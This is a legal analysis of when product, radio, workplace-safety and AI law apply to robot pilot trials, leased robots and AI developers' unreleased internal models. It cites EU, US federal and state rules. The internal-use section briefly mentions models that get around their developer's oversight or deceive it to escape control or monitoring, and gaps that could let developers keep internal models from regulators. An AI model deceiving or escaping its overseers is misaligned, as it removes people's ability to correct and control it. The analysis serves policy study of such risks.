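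The exception in section 2.805(d) is the closest thing in US federal law to a general rule for pilot trials. For common radios such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, a maker may operate an unauthorised device to evaluate its performance and find out whether customers will accept it, as long as the device is still in development or pre-production. The radio must already comply with the technical rules. If the trial takes place away from the maker's own site, the device must carry a notice that the FCC has not authorised it and that it is not for sale or lease. When the trial ends, the maker must take the device back or disable it.

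The rule requires no application and sets no maximum length for a trial. It expressly permits trials of customer acceptance, which the FDA would treat as test marketing if the product were an uncleared medical device.

The company may not lease out a robot it operates under this exception. To charge rent during the trial, it can get the robot authorised first or apply for an experimental licence to run a *market trial*. It can also take orders before authorisation through conditional sales contracts, provided it tells buyers that delivery depends on authorisation. Older guidance may mention a different exception, for offering pre-production devices to businesses but not to homes, which was in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) but is not in the current text.

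Since 28 July 2026, the country of manufacture has also mattered. Constantin (2026), in *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears*, reports that the FCC added foreign-made humanoid robots to its Covered List of equipment it treats as a national security risk. According to *US Is Banning Foreign Robots* (2026), the definition is broad enough to include robot vacuum cleaners, but the restriction covers only new models that need FCC approval. The FCC can make exceptions, and TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* mentions a waiver for Intel's foreign-made factory robots.

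The listing probably affects trials as well as sales. Conditional sales contracts and trade-show displays are allowed only for devices that the FCC could authorise under its rules or a waiver, which seems to rule out a new foreign-made humanoid. The exception for customer evaluation does not have that condition, but users must comply with existing FCC rules, and the import rules still apply. A foreign maker should get written confirmation from the FCC before shipping even one robot for a free trial.

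### Workplaces

Workplace safety law applies whether or not a robot is on the market, so it covers a prototype on loan from the day staff work near it. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but its general standards on guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance apply. Inspectors can also use industry robot standards as evidence that a hazard is recognised.

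The robot's maker owes these duties to its own engineers. OSHA's policy for shared worksites also allows inspectors to cite a company that creates a hazard for another company's staff, so a maker that controls its robots in a customer's warehouse can face a citation alongside the customer.

One rule resembles a check before use, because employers may normally use electrical equipment only if a recognised laboratory has certified it. For equipment built for one customer, the manufacturer's own test data can be enough if the employer keeps them. A warehouse manager who plugs in an uncertified prototype charging dock may break this rule even before using the robot.

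OSHA can inspect a workplace without waiting for an accident, fine the employer and require it to remove the hazard. It needs a court order to stop dangerous work immediately, and it cannot order the maker to recall a robot. The Act protects employees but not patients or visitors. About half the states run their own approved programmes. In the others, the federal Act does not cover state and local government staff, such as nurses at a county hospital.

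### One humanoid robot at three sites

A company in Ohio builds a humanoid robot that fetches and carries. On 1 March 2027 it lends one robot each, free for ten weeks, to a private hospital in Pennsylvania, a family in Kentucky and a warehouse in Georgia. The hardware is identical, and the FCC has not yet authorised it.

| Site and use | Authority | When it can act | Needed before the start |
|---|---|---|---|
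| All three | FCC | When the company operates or markets the robot | Compliance with technical limits and a notice on the robot |
| Hospital, carrying linen | OSHA | When staff work near the robot | No federal approval |
| Hospital, monitoring patients | FDA and OSHA | When the study or the supply of the monitoring software begins | Ethics board review and usually consent, plus an FDA application if the risk is significant |
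| Home | CPSC | When the company sends the robot out | No federal approval |
| Warehouse | OSHA | When staff work near the robot | No federal approval |

In the hospital, the robot carries linen for the first month. This is not a medical purpose, so the FDA has no role. In April the company wants to add software that uses the robot's camera to estimate patients' breathing rates and warns nurses when a rate rises, which is a medical device function. If nurses keep counting breaths at the usual times and act only on their own count, the study may fit the exemption for diagnostics that staff confirm by an established method.

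If the ward manager then halves the night rounds because the robot is monitoring patients, a missed warning could lead to a patient's death. The study now presents a significant risk, and the company has to stop relying on the robot until the FDA allows the study to proceed. The software has not changed, so the company may not notice the problem unless its agreement with the hospital requires the ward to report changes in routine.

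No ethics board has to review the home trial, and the family signs only what the company's lawyers ask for. If the company starts charging $300 a month in April, it is leasing an unauthorised radio device and the FCC can act, even though the safety risk has not changed. If the company switches on the breathing software to watch a grandfather with heart failure, the FDA's rules apply. That study would be harder to justify at home than in the hospital, because nobody at home can confirm the readings.

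**Warehouse.** On 12 April the robot grips a worker's hand and breaks two fingers. The warehouse must record the injury, but must report it to OSHA within 24 hours only if the worker is admitted to hospital for treatment or loses a finger or an eye. OSHA could inspect and cite the warehouse, and possibly the robot company, but it has no power over the robot in Kentucky.

But the company now knows that an identical hand is in a family's kitchen. If the accident points to a defect that could seriously injure someone at home, the company must report it to the CPSC, even though the family has had no problems with its robot. It should also withdraw the robot from the home and the hospital while it investigates. If the company had lent robots only to warehouses, and consumers did not customarily use that kind of machine, it would not have had to tell the CPSC, and no federal safety agency could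 have ordered a recall.

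## Leased robots and robots supplied as a service

The humanoid robots in the previous example were on free loan. Suppliers of commercial robots usually leave them with a customer for longer and charge for their use, often without selling them. The customer may pay by the month, hour or crate. Companies market many of these contracts as "robots as a service", but the phrase has no legal meaning and covers contracts that trigger product law in different ways.

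In a *plain rental*, the customer has the robot and the customer's staff run it. In a *supervised rental*, the customer also has the robot, but the maker's staff watch it or operate it remotely. In a *work-only service*, the maker keeps and runs its robots and sells only the work, such as cleaned floors or packed crates.

| | Plain rental | Supervised rental | Work-only service |
|---|---|---|---|
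| Event that triggers EU machinery law | First rental | First rental | First use for real work |
| Manufacturer | Maker | Maker | Maker |
| Deployer of the robot's AI | Customer | Customer, probably with the maker | Maker |
| Employer with safety duties | Customer | Customer for its staff, maker for its remote staff | Maker for its crew, customer for its staff nearby |

The deployer row matters only for functions the AI Act still covers, such as software that scores warehouse staff. One contract can also mix the arrangements. If the maker's crew runs the robots by day and the customer's staff run them at night, the maker has probably supplied the robots by the time the customer's first night shift takes over.

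### Renting out a robot in the EU

A rental transfers possession, so the maker places a finished robot on the market when it first agrees to rent it out. The conformity assessment, CE marking and instructions must be ready by then. The customer's first use normally adds no new duty for the maker. Under the European Commission's *Blue Guide*, a product that was lawful when its maker placed it on the market can still go into service after the law changes.

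If a customer rents a finished robot on 15 January 2027 and switches it on in February, the Machinery Directive applies, even though the Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January. The robot therefore does not have to meet the regulation's new cybersecurity requirements, which industry groups asked the EU to postpone in CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026). It is less certain which law applies to a robot that cannot work until someone installs it on site, because its maker may have to show compliance when the robot enters service.

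Many makers sell their robots to a leasing company, which rents them out. The sale places the robots on the market, and the leasing company is probably a distributor. Article 15 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires distributors to check that each machine has its CE marking, declaration of conformity and instructions in the right language. The definition of a distributor has no exception for finance, so a bank that finances robots and never sees them may have this duty without expecting it.

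Remote supervision does not change when the law begins to apply, because the customer still has the robot, but it does affect the design. For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation limits the supervisory function to starting and stopping the machine and moving it to a safe position. A maker whose remote staff regularly steer the robot's arm should assess that as remote control, which has its own risks.

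### Selling only the work

When a customer pays only for the work robots do, the customer may never possess a robot, so there may be no supply. Machinery law still applies because its definition of putting into service does not mention supply. The same is true of a paid pilot that the maker's engineers run. The maker must comply before its robots start paid work.

When a maker puts a machine into service itself, the European Union's Machinery Regulation applies only if the maker does so "for its own use". The recitals indicate that this includes a maker that operates its own robots to carry a customer's goods. They contrast making a machine available to another person with a manufacturer using the machine itself, so the test is who uses the machine, not who benefits. For example, a builder who makes an excavator and digs trenches for clients is using the excavator himself.

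It can be difficult to tell a work-only service from a rental. If the robots stay on the customer's premises overnight and the customer's shift manager assigns their jobs, the maker has given up much of its control. The Blue Guide's wording does not clearly separate the two. It describes making available as a transfer of ownership, possession or "any other right", but placing on the market as a transfer of "any other property right". A customer's contractual right to direct a particular robot fits the first phrase better than the second.

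Under the international accounting standard IFRS 16, a contract contains a lease if the customer controls the use of an identified asset. There is usually no lease if the supplier can swap the machines at any time and would benefit from doing so. This accounting treatment does not bind a product safety authority, but a company that reports a contract as a lease will struggle to argue that it kept its robots.

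Whether a maker rents out its robots or runs them itself matters most under laws that do not cover own use. A maker that rents out connected robots after 11 December 2027 must comply with the Cyber Resilience Act and provide security updates for years. A maker that runs identical robots itself has arguably not made them available on the market, and so does not have these duties. Machinery law fills part of the gap by requiring safety controls to withstand tampering, but it does not protect the customer's data. The own-use exception may also be weaker than it looks. *The New Blue* (2022), by the law firm Cooley, notes that a Blue Guide example about a maker's own employees appears to conflict with it.

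A maker that runs a robot itself and later rents it out first supplies the robot when the rental begins. If it runs the robot from June 2027 and rents it out in January 2028, the robot must meet the Cyber Resilience Act in full. A robot rented out since June 2027 is exempt from most of the Act.

Employers keep their duties under national laws that implement EU directives, regardless of who owns the robot. They must ensure that the equipment their staff use is suitable and safe. Employers who share a workplace must also cooperate on safety, so a warehouse operator cannot rely entirely on the robot company to protect the warehouse's staff.

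### Robots that consumers meet

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer products supplied "in the context of providing a service", including, according to its recitals, products to which consumers are directly exposed during the service. If a hotel rents a robot that brings towels to guests, the regulation covers safety risks that machinery law and other specific laws leave out. The regulation excludes vehicles that a transport company operates and consumers only ride in, so it does not cover driverless taxis.

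Exposure brings a robot within the subject matter of the regulation, but the duties still depend on placing the product on the market or making it available there. A cleaning company that builds its own robots and sends them into homes with its staff could argue that it supplies householders with a cleaning service, not a robot. That argument is reasonable if the staff control the robot throughout, but much weaker if they leave it in the home for the week and the householder starts it from a phone.

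Under the Machinery Regulation's recitals, the maker of a machine that normally provides a service to consumers should design it to allow for their lack of experience. The maker has less responsibility for rentals it could not reasonably expect. In the Blue Guide, for example, the Commission does not hold a manufacturer responsible when a rental firm hires out its professional machine tools to untrained consumers.

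### Returned, updated and rented again

A leased robot that comes back after a year, gets a new battery and goes to another customer is not a new product. It must meet the law that applied when it was first rented out, and later rentals do not count as placing it on the market again. Spare parts that perform better than the originals do not change this if the robot stays within the use and performance range its maker designed it for. If the robot's safety depends on how it is installed, EU rules on work equipment require the second customer, as the employer, to have it inspected after assembly at the new site and before work starts.

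A used robot that has worked only in Texas enters the EU market for the first time when its owner rents it out in Spain, so it must meet current EU rules however old it is. A robot that goes from Spain to Texas for repair and comes back does not enter the EU market a second time.

Software is harder to classify. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, the old directive gave little guidance on substantial modification and left national bodies, manufacturers and integrators to judge for themselves. Article 3(16) of the new regulation is clearer. As with updates during a pilot, a change is substantial only if the maker did not plan it and it makes the machine more dangerous. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that force a change to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong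 enough.

The definition of a substantial modification is narrow because it requires new protective measures. If an unplanned update makes a robot more likely to bump into people, and the maker responds with extra training and a warning label, the modification is not substantial on a literal reading. The Blue Guide's general test for software does not require new protective measures, but the guide is not binding, while the regulation is. The maker would still have to correct the robot if it no longer met the safety requirements.

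Whether an update was planned depends on how precisely the maker described it in the risk assessment. "We will improve the software" is too vague to show much. It is far more useful to state that new models will keep within a speed of one metre per second, a load of 15 kilograms and the existing safety zones. In April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, which is drafting the Commission's new guide, reported "slow progress" on substantial modification in its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026). None of the four chapters that IBF Solutions lists as published by November covers the topic.

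Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer of the modified machine. A warehouse that installs its own control model on a rented robot could therefore take on the manufacturer's duties without owning the robot. Leasing companies face a stricter rule under Article 17, which makes a distributor the manufacturer if it changes a product in a way that *might* affect compliance, even if the machine needs no new protective measures. It is safer for a leasing company to let the original manufacturer install all updates, or to get that manufacturer's written approval for each one.

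A control model can also be a separate product. Machinery law treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component if a company places it on the market independently. A firm that sells person-detection software for other companies' rented robots must therefore assess the software itself. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) likewise apply the AI Act's high-risk test to AI outside the product, and mention software updates, add-ons and remote services.

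### Rental and unsold use in the United States

No US federal law requires the maker of an ordinary warehouse robot to assess it before renting it out, so the difference between the three arrangements matters less in the US. The US radio rules apply to all three because they cover leasing and operation as well as sale.

The FDA regulates laser products, including the laser scanners on robots. Its rules treat a person who leases a product as a purchaser, unless the lease is for subleasing. The agency's policy on electronic products that a company makes solely for its own business might help a provider that sells only the robot's work, but the policy does not fit well when the robot works at a customer's site.

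A company that rents out medical devices would gain little by arguing that it does not hold them for sale. In 1975 a federal appeals court accepted that practitioners who used Diapulse machines to treat patients held them for sale within the meaning of another provision of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

Consumer product law covers a robot rented or lent free to a family. A robot that a cleaning firm's staff operate in the family's home is harder to classify. In 1981 two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the law covered amusement rides, which customers enjoy but the operator controls. Congress then excluded rides fixed to one site, but did not settle whether the law covers other products that consumers enjoy and operators control.

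Renting out a robot again does not by itself require new federal approval, but updating it can. The maker of a cleared medical device must notify the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the agency has already authorised a plan for that change. A new control model does not normally affect the robot's radio approval if the radio works as before. In a workplace, the second customer must deal with the hazards at its own site, whatever the first customer did.

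### Example: 20 robots and two customers

A Danish maker of one-armed mobile robots agrees on 8 February 2027 to rent 20 finished robots to a retailer for 12 months from 1 March. It places them on the market on 8 February. Their person-detection system uses a kind of machine learning that requires assessment by a notified body. The maker chooses *type-examination*, in which the notified body examines the design once. The maker then checks that every robot matches the approved type and puts a CE marking on each. Under *unit verification*, the notified body would have had to examine all 20.

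When the leases end, the retailer renews 15 of them, and the maker installs only security patches on those robots. The maker installs a new control model on the other five and rents them to a hospital laundry from 3 April 2028. The number of new assessments depends on what the new model changes.

| Event | New placings on the market | New machinery design assessments |
|---|---|---|
| First rental of 20 robots | 20 | 1 |
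| Renewal of 15 leases | 0 | 0 |
| Five robots rented again after a planned update | 0 | 0 |
| Five robots rented again after a substantial modification | 5 | 1 |

If the updated model grips laundry bags better and stays within the limits in the first risk assessment, the update was planned, and the totals remain at 20 placings on the market and one assessment.

Suppose instead that the model lets the robots move twice as fast among people, which the maker had not planned, and they now need a second laser scanner connected to the safety controller. This is a substantial modification, so the maker must assess the changed design and put the five robots through the CE process again before the laundry uses them. The totals rise to 25 placings on the market and two assessments. The maker does not have to repeat tests on parts such as the battery if it can show that the change does not affect them.

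The Cyber Resilience Act has to be considered separately. All 20 robots reached the market before its main duties began on 11 December 2027, so most of those duties apply only to robots that the maker substantially modifies later. The Act's recitals give a new input element as an example of a feature that can increase cybersecurity risk, whether or not it arrives with a security update (European Union, 2024). If the new model also accepts spoken instructions from laundry staff, the five robots may therefore need a cybersecurity assessment and years of security support, even if the update was planned under machinery law. The maker could avoid this by leaving out the voice feature.

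If the maker delays the substantial modification until September 2028, the five robots would also have to meet the new AI requirements in machinery law, which are due to apply by 2 August that year. The 15 unchanged robots at the retailer would not have to meet them.

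## Internal use of advanced AI models by their developers

An AI developer that uses its own model has no customer contract to show when that use began, whereas a company that leases robots has contracts showing when it supplied them. The developer often makes no announcement either, and it may rely on the model for months before selling it, or never sell it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

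The months of internal use before a model's release can carry more risk than later sales. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers often give their own staff versions of a model that lack the safeguards customers get, including "helpful-only" versions trained to comply with any request. Inside the company, a model may read private code, change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Developers have strong reasons to give these powers to their most capable model, especially to speed up work on the next one.

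Product law is poorly suited to developers' internal use of advanced AI models. A model that helps train its successor can affect people outside the company even if nobody outside ever uses it, whereas a toaster that never leaves the factory can injure only the people in the factory.

### Systems and models in the AI Act

Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers *systems* that a provider puts into service, but general-purpose *models* only once a provider places them on the market. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act shows that the 2026 amendment did not change this wording.

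A developer that gives its staff in Paris a finished coding assistant has probably put a system into service, as any company does when it builds a tool for its own use. This creates few duties, because a coding assistant is not normally high-risk. The Act's rules on dangerous capabilities, which include duties to evaluate models, report incidents and protect against theft, apply to the model inside the assistant. The developer could therefore accept that the assistant is in service and still deny that it has any of these duties.

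The developer's second argument rests on the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (Article 3(63)). The natural reading is that the exclusion covers models still under development. Read literally, however, it could also cover a finished model that does research for its developer, the use that most worries safety researchers.

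### Recital 97

The legislature tried to connect the two triggers in the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, which contains four relevant statements:

- if a provider builds its own model into its own system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model should count as placed on the market;
- the duties for models should not apply if the provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights;
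- models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations";
- the definition should leave out a model that has not yet reached the market and serves *only* research, development and prototyping.

The exception for internal processes applies only if the use is not essential to serving outside customers and does not affect people's rights in the EU. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines list internal use that fails either condition among their examples of placing a model on the market. A model that ranks the developer's own job applicants in Berlin would therefore count as placed on the market, even if the company could easily manage without it.

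Neither the recital nor the Commission's example defines "essential". One possible test is whether the company could keep providing the service if it switched the model off. Under that test, a model that drafts meeting minutes would not be essential, but one that writes most of the code for a commercial service probably would be. Using AI to write that much code is no longer unusual. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code.

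Using an existing model for research on the next one is harder to classify. The next model will be a product, but the developer can argue that it could have built that model without AI help, only more slowly. A court could accept that argument, or it could decide that the existing model became essential once the company reorganised its research around it.

This question may not matter for the largest models because of the statement about systemic risk. That statement comes directly after the exception, so the most natural reading is that the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. The word "relevant" leaves some doubt, because a developer could argue that no obligation is relevant until it has placed the model on the market. The Commission's list of examples does not settle this, since it includes internal processes without separating models with systemic risk from others.

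A deeper objection is that all of this comes from a recital, which cannot override the Act's articles. The articles define placing on the market as requiring a supply, and a developer that keeps its model to itself has not supplied it to anyone. The recital is legitimate if it only clarifies that definition, but if it adds a new kind of placing on the market, a developer could ask the Court of Justice to disregard it.

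The definition in Article 3(68) of the Act gives slight support to the Commission's position. A company that integrates a model into a system is a "downstream provider" even if the model is its own, so the legislature had vertically integrated companies in mind when it wrote the articles as well as the recitals. But the definition applies only to providers of systems, and it does not state when the model reaches the market.

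### The exception for scientific research

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models built solely for scientific research, along with their output. For an AI company, the question is whether research on AI qualifies as scientific research.

Pistillo argues that most internal use does not count as scientific research under the EU AI Act. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the resulting system reaches the market or enters service. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows a similar distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant or improving a manufacturing process.

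Pistillo draws two tests from this comparison, one based on the scale of the research and the other on its purpose. Both would exempt "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as a hidden backdoor, so that they can study it. Both would probably also exempt small models built to investigate how neural networks work internally. An internal model that improves the training of commercial models, or helps the company make better use of its chips, would not be exempt.

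The comparison with chemicals is useful but limited, because a tonnage threshold makes sense for a toxic substance but has no obvious equivalent in AI research. Scale is also a poor test of whether research is scientific, as Pistillo acknowledges with the example of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. By contrast, under a recital of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, scientific research should be read broadly to include technological development and privately funded work. The purpose test is also difficult to apply, because a general finding about how models learn may later be used in a product.

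The words "specifically" and "sole" limit the exception more than either test does. A general-purpose model that its developer intends to sell later was not developed solely for science, however much research it does in the meantime. A developer has a better argument for the exception if it trains a model only to do AI research and never sells it. If a company builds a research-only system around a general-purpose model, the system may be exempt, but it is unclear whether the model is too.

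### Is internal use covered unless it is scientific research?

Pistillo concludes that a model or system comes under the Act once the company makes it available internally, unless the research exception applies. Work before that point stays outside the Act under Article 2(8), which excludes development. Pistillo considers this the best way to read the provisions together but accepts that the question is still open.

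The conclusion rests on four routes into the Act:

1. The developer puts a system into service for its own use in the EU.
2. The developer places a system on the market by using it in its own business.
3. The developer's staff in the EU use the system, which makes the company a deployer there.
4. The developer uses the system outside the EU, but people in the EU use the output.

The strongest basis for applying the AI Act to internal use is that the developer puts the system into service, because Article 3(11) expressly includes own use. The weakest is that using a system in one's own business places it on the market. Pistillo supports this reading with the EU's deforestation regulation, under which a company's use of goods in its own business counts as commercial activity. But placing on the market also requires a supply on the market. Pistillo concedes that this reading would remove most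 of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

The EU AI Act can cover internal use because the developer is a deployer in the EU or because the system's output is used there. Both routes concern systems rather than models, and a deployer's duties are light unless the system is high-risk. A developer whose engineers in Dublin use an internal coding assistant may be a deployer under the Act and have almost nothing to do as a result. To reach the duties for models, Pistillo has to rely on recital 97, arguing that the developer has put the system into service and the model inside it therefore counts as placed on the market.

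Pistillo's best argument for taking that step is that the Act would otherwise produce an odd result. Internal models become useful when developers connect them to code, computers and data, which turns them into systems. If the model duties did not follow, the Act would apply to an in-house system built on a weak, specialised model but exempt the same developer's most capable general-purpose models. That result is possible, though, because the legislature deliberately left "putting into service" out of the trigger for models, and product law often does not cover things that a company never supplies.

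The phrase "in the Union" is a more practical obstacle. Article 3(11) covers own use in the Union, and placing a model on the market means the Union market. Pistillo says it is unclear how courts will interpret either. On the plain wording, an American developer that lets only its staff in San Francisco use a model has not put the model into service in the EU. It can probably keep it that way by blocking access from its European offices, which causes little disruption if most of its research staff work elsewhere.

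Claude Mythos Preview shows how much it matters where a model is supplied. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model, which has strong hacking abilities, to a small group of mainly American companies instead of releasing it publicly. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that the European Commission tried for weeks to get access and failed. Supplying a model to other companies would normally be enough to place it on the market, but Anthropic supplied this one mostly to companies outside the EU.

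Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier relied instead on Anthropic's promise to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to GMT8 Press, he said this promise required Anthropic to assess and reduce the risks of a service whether or not it offered that service in Europe. Kwon and Casper, however, think the code covers only models already within the Act's scope. If they are right, a signatory has no duties under the code for a model it keeps out of the EU entirely.

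### Duties that reach back before release

A developer that releases its model in the EU cannot assume that the internal period before release was unregulated. For models with systemic risk, the European Commission expects the provider to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, which it considers to start with the large pre-training run.

The first duty can arise even earlier. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk. Developers plan their computing power in advance, so the Commission tells them to estimate the total before a training run starts. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the notification duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that sincerely plans to keep a model internal can therefore argue that it has nothing to notify.

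The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show compliance, contains more detailed commitments. Pistillo quotes several that concern internal use:

- under Measure 4.2, a signatory continues to develop or *use* a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable;
- under Measure 7.1, its report on the model describes how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models;
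- under Measure 7.3, the report outlines how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

The code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, but signatories must submit the detailed report only when they place a model on the market. Kwon and Casper note that before then, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework, which describes its procedures rather than the abilities of a particular internal model.

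The Commission considers that one pre-training run normally yields one model. Suppose a developer sells a chatbot in the EU and later trains a much stronger version from the same run, for use only by its staff. On the Commission's approach, the stronger version belongs to a model that is already on the market, so the provider must include it in the continuing risk assessment, regardless of the arguments about recital 97.

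A new pre-training run starts a new model, and the same uncertainty applies to it. The position is less clear if a developer keeps a large model internal and uses its outputs to train a smaller one for sale (distillation). The Commission mentions distillation as one reason it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, but does not say whether selling the small model also places the large one on the market.

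The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But the AI Office does not check models before release. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos* points out that models with systemic risk, unlike high-risk systems, do not need a conformity assessment. Even if internal use counted as placing a model on the market, a developer would not need permission to begin it.

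### California and New York

Two American states have addressed internal use directly. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Both concern *frontier models*, which are trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold.

Both states define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model, so a model that stays inside the company does not trigger this duty. On its own, this duty would leave the same gap as the EU rules for models.

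The two laws also contain separate duties for internal use, which apply only to *large* frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must review its risk assessments before it decides to deploy a model or to "use it extensively internally". It must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of internal use. The table follows Kwon and Casper's comparison of the two laws.

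| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Public report on a model | Before deployment to a third party | Before deployment to a third party |
| Confidential summary on internal use | Normally every quarter | Every quarter |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people face imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
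| Registration of developers | None | Every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act |

The main weakness in both laws is that neither defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff, the computing power, the importance of the work or the length of use. For example, a developer might give a model to 30 researchers who run thousands of copies day and night. This would be a small trial by headcount, but probably the company's largest internal use of AI by the amount of work the model does.

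Linking the internal-use duties to revenue is also questionable. A well-funded company that has trained a very capable model but sells nothing may have less than $500 million in revenue. It would have some duties under both laws, but not those written for internal use, even though its model is entirely internal. The threshold spares small companies paperwork, which is reasonable when their models are small, but a company that can pay for 10^26 operations of training can afford to write a quarterly summary.

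New York's law applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. It might not cover a developer that has no staff or computers in New York and no customers there for the model. Location is less of a problem for California, because many of the leading developers work there.

### The federal bills of 2026

Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by early December 2026, but its members had made three serious proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California's rules on internal use would still apply.

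Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** is the closest to traditional product law because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The requirement is a strong control on models that reach the public, but a developer that never applied for approval could keep using its model internally unless other parts of the bill prevent it.

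**The FRONTIER Act** has a broader aim. Capitol Releases' *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* describes the July 2026 version as a framework for both developing and deploying the most advanced models, with duties that depend on the developer's size. But a supporter's statement, also published by Capitol Releases, says the transparency reports would come before deployment, as they do under the state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of the bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

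The draft from which the bill came raises two concerns about internal use. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with state laws, it covers only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so a research company with no sales would be outside it. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident also omits cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. Such an incident is most likely to happen inside the company, and a developer could notice it long before any customer was affected.

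The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into development. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Neither measure depends on a release. The evaluators could see a model while only the staff are using it, access that the other approaches lack. However, most of the measures would start 18 months after enactment, and the proposal had only one Republican backer in early December.

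According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. This requirement applies to developers whether or not they release a new model.

### What regulators can know about internal models

Kwon and Casper compare the EU rules, the two state laws and an earlier federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, and find three gaps. The most visible is uncertain scope, for example because the word "extensively" is undefined. This gap is particularly clear in the 2025 bill, which would require developers to give the government information on request but would apply its ban on deploying noncompliant models only when a model left the developer's custody.

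Another gap is that product law assesses a finished version, which companies have reason to keep stable for their customers, while an internal model can change every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that its developer assesses in January and then fine-tunes, connects to new tools and gives new tasks throughout February. By March it may be able to do far more than the assessment found, though no single change was large enough for the company to report. The EU code and the state laws all ask for updates after a significant change, but the company mainly decides what is significant.

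The third gap is that regulators may not know what to ask about. They can learn about products from customers' complaints, journalists' tests and competitors' teardowns, but they have no such evidence about internal models. To show that the law covers a developer, an authority may also need to know how much computation was used to train a model and how the model is used, but it can demand that information only from developers the law covers. New York's register helps to identify the companies but does not list their internal models. California's whistleblower rules may help more, because employees can know things about internal models that outsiders cannot.

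Kwon and Casper studied legal texts but did not examine what companies have reported under them, so their paper shows what a developer could keep from regulators, not that any developer has done so. They wrote before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, but the information gap remains because the office still has to learn that an internal model exists before it can ask about it.

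They suggest triggers based on what a system does, such as performing work the company relies on, reaching sensitive infrastructure or running with reduced safeguards. These triggers would match the risk well, but regulators would depend on the company's own description. A limit on the computing power a company uses for *running* an unassessed model would be easier to check, but it would catch some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones, since a model needs little computing power to do something harmful once.

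### A line drawn by the company

Kwon and Casper observe that an internal model may go from experiment to everyday tool without a clear point of deployment. A company can set that point itself. In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), OpenAI describes a review required before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before it is released. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for the next step.

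This division suits AI better than the legal one because it treats staff use as a stage with its own risks. It also produces a decision with a date, which would help an authority or a court determine when internal use began. But OpenAI chose where to draw the line, decides what counts as research, and can change both. Researchers can also do a great deal with a model before they ask to share it with other staff.

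State law could make such a line partly binding. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its published safety framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. Skipping an internal review could therefore break the law if the framework includes that review, but probably only the company can enforce reviews it keeps in a separate policy. A developer might prefer to describe its reviews in general terms in the framework and keep the details elsewhere.

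### Example: an unreleased model writes code for a European service

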